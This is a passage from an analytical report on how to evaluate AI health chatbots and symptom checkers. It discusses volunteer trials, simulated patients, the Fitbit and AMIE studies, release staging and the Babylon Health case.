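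To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have held back a symptom on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

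The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two others, it began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. Two GPT-4o users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had written that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of a bleed around the brain, so the different advice may not show the inconsistency that Bean and colleagues describe. The advice to the first user was still dangerous, because those symptoms can also mean meningitis. GPT-4o should have treated them as an emergency however the headache began.

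The second loss arose because participants struggled to pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the answer key. Participants wrote down 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of these were on the key, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the American Academy of Family Physicians concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking questions. That would address only the first loss. At most half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct final answer. If better questions had brought the models back to naming a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants had still used only half of the correct suggestions, about 48% of participants would have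 named one, roughly the same as in the control group. If participants had instead written down every relevant condition the models did mention, 69% would have succeeded. Better questions would probably also make the answers shorter, clearer and easier to use, so the two problems aren't completely separate, but a developer who improves only the questions may gain less than expected.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

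Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They added this analysis after registering the plan for the main trial, so it is more exploratory.

The researchers first tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the ten cases. A high exam score did little to predict how well people would do with the same model on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the case. Some exam scores are rough because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered the bleed around the brain.

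The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it a case and the same two questions, and told it to use plain language, not invent symptoms, and consult one of the three models before answering. They ran each combination of case and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
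| Simulated users | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions, and none of the drop in accuracy at choosing an action. It also did not reproduce the variation among people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated users chose the right action either every time or never.

The simulated users' scores were a poor guide to which cases people would find difficult. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on a case, people did too, on average. The slopes for the action were between 0.20 and 0.33, which may be slightly too low because all-or-nothing scores flatten the slope even when the order of difficulty is right. The slopes for the condition were between −0.17 and −0.01, with no sign of a relationship.

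This weakens the evidence from several tests described earlier. August AI, Verily and the MoBayes researchers all used simulated patients, so their results show how a system performs with a patient who has all the details of the case at hand. Such tests can still reveal faults. If a chatbot misses an emergency even when a simulated patient reports every symptom, the developer should fix that before recruiting volunteers. But a good score doesn't show that people using the chatbot would make good decisions.

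GPT-4o with a short prompt was a crude stand-in, and developers have since tried to make simulated users more realistic. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental health chatbots, the simulated users wrote polished messages of several paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told them to match their persona's way of writing and to leave if they expected no more useful information, and many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared LLM patients with human actors in consultations about breathing problems. The LLMs reproduced the clinical content well but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. Even an LLM that matched the actors perfectly would differ from typical users, because actors trained to play patients do too.

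The choice of model to play the patient also affects the results. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with Qwen3.5-27B as the patient each time. This makes the comparison between the nine fairer, but if Qwen describes symptoms more clearly than people do, all nine will look better than they are.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for checking simulated conversations against real ones before relying on them. For symptom checkers, the Oxford trial's conversations are public and make a good starting point. A tester can give a simulator the same ten cases and compare it with the trial's participants on how often they leave out each important symptom and which action they finally choose. The tester should repeat the comparison on other cases, since a developer could tune a simulator to match these ten.

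### Objections to the Oxford trial

The most obvious criticism is that the models tested are out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that people using them would necessarily benefit. One of the researchers, a family doctor, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions "suggest the same problems remain". The evidence only partly supports this. The ChatGPT Health study and its replication found mistakes in newer models, but neither used volunteers. Hua and colleagues found that 2026 models still often give advice before asking for missing information, so they are likely to keep missing details that users leave out. No study has yet tested how well people pick out the right suggestion from newer models' answers.

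The scoring makes the gap in naming conditions look larger than it is. An answer counted as correct if any one of the listed conditions was on the key, which favours long lists. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and many may have seen no reason to list every possibility once they had decided what to do. The choice of action doesn't have this problem because people and models alike had to give a single answer. The gap there was at least 12 points, much smaller than the 60 points in the headline comparison.

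Critics can also object that the participants weren't ill. Someone in pain can answer questions that the written case doesn't cover, and has a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer who is paid £2.25 whatever they decide. But the volunteers had a written description of the symptoms, while real patients may be frightened or not realise that a symptom matters. Low motivation could explain why all the groups scored poorly, but it doesn't explain as well why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who were paid the same.

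### When people only read the advice

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a German trial conducted in March 2024. In it, 600 laypeople judged the urgency of a case drawn from the Reddit set, saw a result from either Ada or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and then judged the urgency again. The researchers had entered the full case themselves, so participants did not converse with either tool.

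| Right urgency level | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's decisions mainly by leading more of them to choose self-care when it was appropriate. With ChatGPT, fewer people chose self-care in those cases, so it brought no overall benefit even though nobody could leave out a symptom. Decisions in emergencies improved with both systems, but not by a statistically significant amount.

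The trial can't show whether Ada would help people who enter their own symptoms. The researchers chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests. Their figures on how often people accepted correct advice contain an error. They report that 170 people in the Ada group were wrong at first and then saw correct advice, but only about 141 of the group's 301 people were wrong at first.

In separate interviews, 24 people used the systems themselves while thinking aloud. Some who felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diseases, or who disagreed with the advice, decided to see a doctor quickly. A long list of diseases can therefore lead users to seek care sooner, even if the written advice is not urgent.

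### Trials with newer or guided chatbots

No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford design with a 2026 model, so nobody knows whether the gap has narrowed. Two studies looked at chatbots designed to draw out more information, but they measured other outcomes.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), US participants asked both an ordinary chatbot and a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context their own health questions. The Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary chatbot, and its conversations were longer. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of Google's health app received either a minimally instructed chatbot or one of two structured versions that helped them prepare for an appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more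 comprehensive and about equally safe, and participants who had those conversations felt prepared more often.

Both studies suggest that people will accept a more active interviewer. Neither measured whether participants reached the right diagnosis or sought care at the right time. The Fitbit study offers evidence that guided interviews improve a chatbot's list of possible diseases, but a better list may not lead users to make better decisions.

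### Designing a volunteer trial

The control group should use its usual sources, as in the Oxford trial, and the researchers should record what those are. When that trial ran, search engines showed few AI summaries. A control group today would see many more, so the same trial would partly compare one AI product with another. How good the usual sources are also depends on the country. In Britain, for example, the NHS website gives free advice that matches the services users can choose from.

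A third group could read the chatbot's answer to the complete case, as in the German trial. If this group does much better than the people who chat with it, information is getting lost in the conversation. If this group also does badly, the developer needs to make the advice clearer or correct it.

The main outcome should be the action people choose, and the trial should report choices that are too urgent separately from those that are not urgent enough. If the trial also scores the conditions people name, it should ask everyone, including the model alone, for the same number of conditions. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although their decisions were no better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and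 Claude about equally well, while five physicians found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in correct actions, a trial needs about 390 responses per group. A rise from 43% to 48% requires about 1,550. These numbers assume independent responses, so a trial in which each person judges two cases needs somewhat more responses. To compare missed emergencies, researchers need a similar calculation for the emergency cases alone. They also need many different cases, because with only ten, one badly chosen case accounts for a tenth of the result. They should also count dropouts in each group. In the Oxford trial, between 20 and 30 people per group left after the cases had begun, with no sign that one group lost more than the others.

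Before analysing the transcripts, researchers should list the decisive facts of each case. They can then record which facts the user gave, which missing ones the chatbot asked about, whether it gave the right advice and whether the user followed it. A random sample of transcripts is best. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reused the Oxford conversations to study how chatbots communicate, but it selected the longest ones from two cases, which probably contain more confusion and more persistent users than the rest. Raters also need written rules. In the same study, when a model failed to reply, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other for hostility.

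## Testing with real patients

Real patients bring their own symptoms and have a reason to care about the advice, but researchers don't already know the right answers, as they do when volunteers act out cases. Suppose the woman with the sore throat sees a doctor, who looks at her throat, says it is probably a virus and takes no swab. Five days later she is well. The doctor recorded "viral sore throat", so a chatbot that listed a virus first would count as correct. But strep throat often clears up on its own too, so without a swab nobody can tell which she had.

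A chatbot's answer can be compared with a doctor's diagnosis only if the patient sees a doctor. People who do so tend to have symptoms that are worse, last longer or worry them more, so a chatbot's accuracy among these patients may differ from its accuracy among everyone who uses it.

The doctors' diagnoses used to score a chatbot can be wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error. If 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a chatbot that always lists the true disease will score only about 90%, and a chatbot may also get credit for repeating a doctor's mistake. Other diagnoses are too vague to score, as happened in a German emergency department where patients tried Ada and Symptoma.

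Two recent Google studies handled this problem in different ways. In the Fitbit study, participants reported their own diagnoses, which let the researchers include more than a thousand people. In the Boston clinic that tested AMIE, physicians read each patient's medical record eight weeks later. Reviewing records is more reliable, but the study covered only 98 people.

### Five interview styles in the Fitbit app

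The Fitbit study ran from June 2025 to April 2026. All five chatbots used Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their instructions.

| Style | What the chatbot did | p-value against user-led chat |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | Replied as an ordinary chatbot would, on health topics only | – |
| Fixed questions | Worked through a standard list covering onset, severity, what helps and existing illnesses | 0.003 |
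| Flexible questions | Collected the same information in its own words and skipped what didn't apply | under 0.001 |
| Open interview, running list | Chose its own questions and gave its best five diagnoses at every turn | 0.003 |
| Open interview, final list | Chose its own questions and gave diagnoses only at the end | 0.022 |

Each of the four guided styles was more accurate than user-led chat. The correct disease was among the first five in 77.5% of conversations that followed the standard list and in 72.1% of those where the chatbot chose its own questions. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.235), but a developer can still conclude that ordinary medical-school questions provide most of the benefit. The prompts for these open interviews also included an instruction to prefer "specificity over prevalence" and rank diseases by how well they explained the symptoms, even if they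 were uncommon. This discards some of the information that Bayes' rule uses and may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57%, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. The guided styles averaged about 75%, so user-led chat scored about 47% if the gain is in percentage points and about 59% if it is relative. The guided prompts also required five diagnoses, whereas the user-led prompt asked only for a list of possible conditions. If those lists were often shorter, part of the gap comes from list length rather than the interview.

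When the researchers gave the same transcripts to later Gemini models, accuracy rose only slightly. This suggests that missing information and unreliable reference diagnoses limited accuracy more than the model's reasoning did. The test can't show whether a newer model would have asked better questions.

The study evaluated disease lists, so it provides little evidence about triage. The guided prompts placed the advice to seek urgent care at the end of the interview, after the diagnoses. Someone with crushing chest pain might have had to answer several rounds of questions before reading that advice.

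### The 91% without a diagnosis

About 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled. Of these, 13,917 completed at least one conversation, and 1,228 of those (9%) supplied a usable diagnosis. The chatbots listed the reported disease among their first five suggestions for 892 of the 1,228, or 72.6%. Their accuracy across all 13,917 participants could range from 6%, if they were wrong about everybody else, to 98%, if they were right. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 72.6% applies to all users only if people who reported a diagnosis resemble those who didn't.

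Breda and colleagues compared people who reported a diagnosis with those who didn't, and found only small differences in age, gender, weight and type of illness. A program trained to predict who would report a diagnosis did only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.591). However, the researchers took the type of illness from the chatbot's own first diagnosis. If a chatbot told a man with early appendicitis that he had indigestion, and he went into hospital and never answered the follow-up survey, the researchers would have counted him as having indigestion. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the chatbots did worse with people who didn't respond.

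The researchers also removed some failures before scoring. They dropped conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words in total, and those that a Gemini prompt classed as having too little information for any medical assessment. Excluding them makes sense for a comparison with clinicians, who can't diagnose without enough information. But a developer who wants to know how often the product works should count them as failures, because getting enough information from the user is part of the chatbot's job.

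Dropouts can also distort the comparison between styles, even though the researchers assigned patients to the styles at random. If a long interview drives away impatient users, those who finish it probably describe their symptoms more fully than those who left would have. That style would then look more accurate than it is. Testers should report how many people in each group started, finished and supplied a diagnosis, and calculate accuracy both among everyone who started and among those with a diagnosis.

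Sensor data can partly check a chatbot's diagnosis in people who have no confirmed diagnosis. Among 1,546 participants whom the chatbots diagnosed with a respiratory infection, heart rate during sleep and other Fitbit measurements changed in the days before they opened the chat. This supports the idea that many of them were ill. The data can't confirm which infection they had, and wristbands provide no comparable signal for most other complaints.

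The researchers ran a second check with 1,509 members of a US survey panel who had recently received a diagnosis. Top-five accuracy was 77.7% for the panel, compared with 72.6% for the Fitbit users. The paper's main text swaps these two figures, but the results by type of illness in its appendix add up to the figures given here.

Breda and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the results apply beyond Fitbit users. But the panel was an easier test. Its members already knew their diagnosis when they described their illness, and instead of being interviewed by the system, they filled in a structured questionnaire that the researchers reformatted as a chat. Some Fitbit users may also have known their diagnosis before they started, because the app let them report one straight after the conversation.

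Both percentages are probably a little high, because an automatic rater produced them. Where the rater and the clinicians disagreed on the 517 conversations that clinicians had reviewed, it was usually because the rater had accepted a match that the clinicians rejected. Top-one accuracy was far lower, at 43.2% for Fitbit users and 48.8% for the panel. Among Fitbit users, top-five accuracy ranged from 60% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney diseases to 90% for mental health conditions. (Cancer also scored 60%, but only five people reported it.)

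### Clinicians who could only read the transcript

Three family physicians took part in the comparison with the chatbots. For each of the 517 conversations, two of them read the transcript with the chatbot's diagnoses blacked out, and each wrote a list of five possible diagnoses. The third ranked all three lists, seeing them in random order and without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's list ranked first in just over half the cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The third physician then learned the reported diagnosis and marked where it appeared on each list.

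The odds ratio of 2.56 in favour of the chatbots is based only on conversations in which either the chatbot or the clinician was right, but not both. The chatbot was right in about 72% of these (2.56 ÷ 3.56). The ratio doesn't mean that the chatbots were right 2.56 times as often overall. If these conversations made up a hypothetical 30% of the total, the chatbots' accuracy would be about 13 percentage points higher than the clinicians'.

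The design put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions, see the patient, read a medical record or look anything up. In one published conversation, a user typed "Fatigue", then "Headache", then said the fatigue had lasted about a year. The chatbot replied with a general list of causes and advice to sleep well and see a doctor. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid. A doctor who suspected the thyroid would have asked about weight gain and feeling cold, but a doctor reading the transcript had to guess the diagnosis without those answers.

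Breda and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect is subtle, because the chatbots also did better than the clinicians on conversations that clinicians judged complete enough for a diagnosis. This reasonably answers the objection that the clinicians had too little information, but it doesn't show that the chatbots interview as well as doctors. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to an interview with a chatbot or a doctor, then compare the resulting lists with a diagnosis that neither had influenced. Another weakness is that the panel had only three physicians, each of whom both wrote and judged lists, so one who wrote unusually poor lists would noticeably lower the clinicians' average.

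### AMIE before a clinic appointment

In the Boston study, patients with an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Their doctor then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Google presented the results in March in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026). In October, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced their publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

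The spring preprint reports 100 patients, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports 98. Both numbers are right because they are patient counts from different stages of the study.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent appointments at the clinic during the study | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Started the session with AMIE | 114 |
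| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Finished the chat and attended the appointment | 98 |

Of the 14 people who started but didn't finish, 12 dropped out because of technical problems, system failures or departures from the protocol. The researchers excluded the other two after learning during the chat that one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem, neither of which the study allowed. Among the 100 who finished, one patient's symptoms cleared up before the appointment, and the clinic had to cancel another's video visit because she was outside Massachusetts.

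Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list.

| Final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In first place | 55 of 98 | 56% | 46–66% |
| Among the first three | 73 of 98 | 74% | 65–82% |
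| Among the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% | 82–94% |

Brodeur and colleagues round the middle figure up to 75%. They also counted suggestions that were "very close, but not exact" as correct, so the scoring was lenient. The 90% figure depends on a list of up to seven diseases, which is more useful to a doctor preparing for a visit than to someone deciding at home.

The eight-week wait gives a disease time to become apparent, but many minor complaints go away. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment without a confirming test. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients than for the 46 with test-confirmed diagnoses.

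One possible reason is that the doctors had AMIE's list before they saw the patient. If a doctor read "viral sinusitis" at the top, found nothing to contradict it and wrote it in the record, the reviewers would later have counted AMIE as correct. The reviewers had not seen AMIE's output, but the doctors whose notes they read often had. Doctors returned surveys on 60 patients and had looked at AMIE's material for 44. They thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of those 44 cases. A future study could avoid this by withholding the list until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

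The published accuracy also combines results from two models, so it doesn't measure either one alone. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. The researchers expected the switch to cause little loss of quality. Google has since replaced both models.

### AMIE's plans against the doctors' plans

AMIE also drew up a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Physicians compared these plans and AMIE's disease lists with those in the doctors' notes, without being told which were AMIE's. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the disease lists or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans. But they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

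The study found no significant difference in safety, but with 98 patients this is weak evidence that the plans were equally safe, since a rare dangerous recommendation could easily have been missing from the sample. The comparison was also uneven because the doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE ruled out fewer diseases because it had less information, and so proposed more tests than necessary.

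To hide the source of each plan, the researchers cut both disease lists to the same length and had a model rewrite the plans in a common format. This was only partly successful. The physicians made a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

AMIE's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong. Its confidence rose during each conversation by a similar amount whether or not its final list contained the correct diagnosis. In the conversations where the list did contain it, AMIE was already more accurate after the first exchange.

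### What zero safety stops can rule out

A physician watched every chat live by video link and could stop it for any of four reasons: an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, serious distress caused by the chat, a potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient. The physician did not have to stop any of the chats.

This result, like a test of 100 emergencies with no misses, rules out only rates above about 3%, with one-sided 95% confidence. A product with a million users could therefore still need about 30,000 interventions.

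Even that limit applies only to patients like those in the study. They were adults who already belonged to the clinic, spoke English as their primary language, used its online portal, had a single complaint and owned a computer, since the video supervision didn't work on a phone. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Most importantly, clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and nobody went on to need it. The study therefore included no emergencies and provides no evidence about how often AMIE would miss one.

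The supervisors spoke up three times, according to the preprint. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats, and mentions one made-up statement.

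These remarks are more informative than the stops. In two of 100 chats (95% interval 0.2% to 7%), a physician thought that something about emergencies needed adding, which nobody would have done for a patient at home. The supervisor also talked to every patient afterwards to clear up errors and worries, so the patients' later behaviour reflects the chatbot and a physician together. Testers running a supervised study should log every remark, decide in advance which ones count as safety events, and report those events alongside the number of stops.

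### Visits, delays and anxiety afterwards

A correct list helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that followed patients from what they intended to do to the care they received. Patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after assessing their symptoms with an AI platform. Xi rates the evidence as "good", the second level on the site's scale.

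Comparing what users planned to do before opening a symptom checker with what they did afterward is closer to measuring what matters than any accuracy score. Surveys such as KFF's and Gallup's show only that some people see a doctor after consulting AI and others skip a visit. But differences between plans and actions are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users plan to see a doctor before they open a symptom checker, and 350 do so within a week. The checker seems to have prevented 50 visits. But if 60 of the 400 would have recovered and stayed at home anyway, only 340 would have gone without the checker, so it added ten visits.

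The total can also hide mistakes. The same drop of 50 visits could come from 80 people who gave up a planned visit and 30 who made a visit they hadn't planned. If five of the 80 needed care, those five are the study's most important result. A clinician who doesn't know what the checker advised should therefore judge whether each person needed care, and the report should list wrongly cancelled visits separately.

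The Boston study can't fill this gap. Nearly all its patients kept their appointments, but they had booked them before they met AMIE, and the study had no comparison group without it. The lack of a comparison group also weakens the claim in the title of Schaekermann's announcement, because we don't know whether the relationship between doctors and patients improved compared with ordinary visits. In interviews, doctors said that patients arrived better organised and that rapport developed faster, and in 33 of 44 surveys they called the material helpful for preparing. These opinions are encouraging, but they come from people who had agreed to take part in a trial of AI, and only ten doctors and 20 patients gave interviews.

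Dangerous delays are the hardest outcome to measure because few users have an emergency. Suppose 5% of people with an emergency wait too long without a symptom checker, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% among those who use one. That takes about 435 emergencies in each group. If 3% of users have an emergency, each group needs about 14,500 people, which is more than the number who completed a conversation in the whole Fitbit study. A trial of a few hundred patients can show whether a checker changes how often people visit doctors, but it is too small to rule out delays in urgent care.

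Anxiety needs its own measure, since reassurance is good for a patient only when it is justified. A user with an abscess who was wrongly reassured would still improve the average score on an anxiety questionnaire. The Boston evidence is anecdotal. Doctors thought that patients who had used AMIE were less anxious than those who had searched the web, while supervisors worried that a chatbot might encourage health anxiety by taking every concern seriously. Researchers could test this better by asking users about their anxiety before the session, right after it and a week later, and reporting the answers separately for people who turned out to need care and people who didn't.

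Patients can also come to trust AI too easily. Their general attitudes to AI improved after a single chat with AMIE and stayed higher after they saw the doctor. Yet fewer than half rated AMIE favourably for honesty and trustworthiness, or felt sure it would keep their information confidential.

### Age, education and language

In the Fitbit study and the survey panel combined, the chatbots were somewhat more accurate for older people and slightly more accurate for women. In the panel alone, they were more accurate for people with advanced degrees and slightly more accurate for those who felt confident finding health information online. Confidence in understanding medical information made no difference. Breda and colleagues describe the effects as subtle, and suggest that age helps because older people have more experience of illness and know which symptoms to mention. Another explanation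 is that more of the older people were describing a long-standing disease whose name they already knew.

These results are too weak to show that the chatbots serve everyone equally well. The participants rated their own literacy, and people who misunderstand health information may not know that they do. Only 27 panel members with a diagnosis had not finished high school. If the chatbots were right for 21 of them, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from 59% to 89%. The results for education and literacy also all come from the questionnaire, which asked everyone the same detailed questions. People who write little or leave out symptoms would probably get less accurate answers in an open chat.

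To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 72% to 62%, a tester needs about 345 people with a known diagnosis in each group. If 9% of users report a diagnosis, as in the Fitbit study, the tester needs to recruit about 3,900 users per group. Recruiting extra people from small groups and following them up by phone is cheaper and leaves fewer missing diagnoses.

Both studies had few older patients compared with their share of medical visits. Only 5% of the Fitbit participants were 70 or older. At the Boston clinic, people over 60 made up more than half of urgent visits, but about half of the study's patients were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer with AMIE because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and illnesses. An older person at home who gives up halfway through a chat gets no advice, and a score based on completed chats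 doesn't include that person.

Neither study measured performance in a language other than English. The Boston clinic excluded anyone whose record listed another primary language, so its results can't be generalized to patients who describe chest pain in Spanish or in halting English.

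## Deciding on release and watching the system in use

Before releasing a symptom checker to the public, a developer has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough and what would justify withdrawing the product later. Both decisions are easier if the developer plans studies in stages, exposing patients to more risk only after the system has passed an easier test. Kopka and Feufel recommend testing first with vignettes, then with lay users, and finally with patients in a three-phase trial like those for new drugs.

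### Four stages and a written safety case

| Stage | Who could come to harm | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Nobody | More missed emergencies than the preset limit allows |
| Volunteers acting out cases | Nobody | Volunteers decide no better than with their usual sources |
| Supervised patients | A few patients, with a clinician ready to step in | Clinicians have to correct urgent advice more often than planned |
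| Controlled trial | Patients using the system alone | More delayed emergencies or needless visits than in the comparison group |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar progression for products built on generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five kinds of clinical test in order of rigour: past patients' data, shadow deployment, standardised patients, clinicians' judgments and prospective studies. In a shadow deployment, the system runs alongside ordinary care but nobody acts on its answers. A developer could use this method to run a checker on live calls to a nurse line without risk to the callers. But the checker couldn't ask its own questions, so the developer would learn little about how well it interviews people.

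Staging takes time, and models change quickly. By the time the results of the Oxford volunteer trial appeared, newer models had replaced all three models it tested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. When a new model replaces the one in the trial, a developer can reasonably reduce the delay by repeating only the vignettes and a small volunteer study, as long as the interview and the layout of the advice stay the same. If they change too, the old trial is weak evidence about the new product.

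The results belong in a safety case, a written argument that the product is safe enough for particular users and a particular purpose. It lists each way the product could cause harm, the evidence that the developer has controlled that risk, and what remains unknown. For the abscess beside the tonsil, an entry might read:

- Hazard: the user doesn't mention a stiff jaw, and the chatbot recommends rest.
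- Control: the chatbot asks every user with a sore throat about opening the mouth and swallowing saliva.
- Evidence: results from vignettes and from volunteers who had to describe the symptoms themselves.
- Remaining risk: users who leave before answering.
- Owner: a named clinician who can block the release.

Even after a good trial, the developer can release the product gradually. If 3% of users have an emergency, the first 10,000 users will include about 300 emergencies. If the checker misses none of them, that is roughly enough to show that its miss rate is below 1%. The first 1,000 users will include only about 30, too few to show this. If the product opened to a million people in the first week, about 30,000 people with emergencies would use it before anyone had counted the misses.

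### Babylon Health's claim to match doctors

Babylon, a London company, marketed its symptom checker well before there was enough evidence to support it. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* describes an early company test in which actors presented 102 vignettes to doctors, nurses and the checker. Babylon reported 90.2% accuracy and 100% safety for its software, against about 75% accuracy and 97% to 98% safety for the clinicians. But even if every vignette was a fair test of safety, 102 cases without an unsafe answer can't rule out a true rate of unsafe answers of nearly 3%.

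In June 2018, Babylon announced at an event in London that its AI could diagnose as accurately as doctors. It also said the system had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for trainee British GPs, where the average pass mark was 72%. The comparison with doctors came from a company study of role-played consultations, in which doctors acted as the patients. Babylon had not yet released the version it tested, so the result did not apply to the app people were using.

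In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) criticised the study. Doctors rather than lay users had entered the symptoms, the company had not tested whether the differences could be due to chance, and one doctor's poor results had made the software look better. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do much worse.

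The study did support the narrower claim that an unreleased version performed about as well as a handful of doctors on cases described by other doctors. That is a reasonable first-stage result, and the next step should have been a trial with laypeople. But by October 2018 Babylon claimed 1.4 million users in the United Kingdom, including the health secretary, according to *Could an app replace your GP?* (Forsdick, 2018). When Ada's researchers tested the public app the following year, it listed possible diseases in only about half the cases.

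Forsdick called the app unregulated apart from self-regulation. More precisely, Babylon had registered the checker in the lowest class of medical device, which let the company declare for itself that it met the rules.

David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the NHS, began posting examples of unsafe advice from Babylon's app in 2017. In one pair of tests, he entered the same details for a woman and a man, both smokers of about 60 with sudden chest pain and nausea. The app suggested a panic attack or depression for the woman and possible heart problems for the man. In February 2020 Babylon called Watkins a troll and said that his roughly 2,400 tests had revealed only 20 genuine errors. Because Watkins chose the cases, that figure of under 1% doesn't show how often the app made errors with users. The 20 confirmed errors were a reason to investigate, whatever Babylon thought of Watkins.

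The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, wrote to Watkins in December 2020 that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share", but the checker stayed on the market. Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. It collapsed in August 2023, when its US businesses filed for bankruptcy and its British arm went into administration. The company had lost large sums on its healthcare contracts, so the collapse is weak evidence about the checker's safety. But investors and health services had relied for years on a claim that no trial with patients had tested.

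### When the FDA treats patient software as a device

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, which regulators infer from labels, advertising and other statements by the seller. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, but only software that supports health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Mondaq's *Developers Take Note* interprets the same position in the 2022 version to mean that software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device.

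The FDA doesn't review every product that meets the definition. Its policy on medical apps lists low-risk functions for which it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of these is using a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a doctor. That describes an old questionnaire checker well, but it is much less clear whether it covers a chatbot that reads medical records, names a probable disease and tells the user to stay at home.

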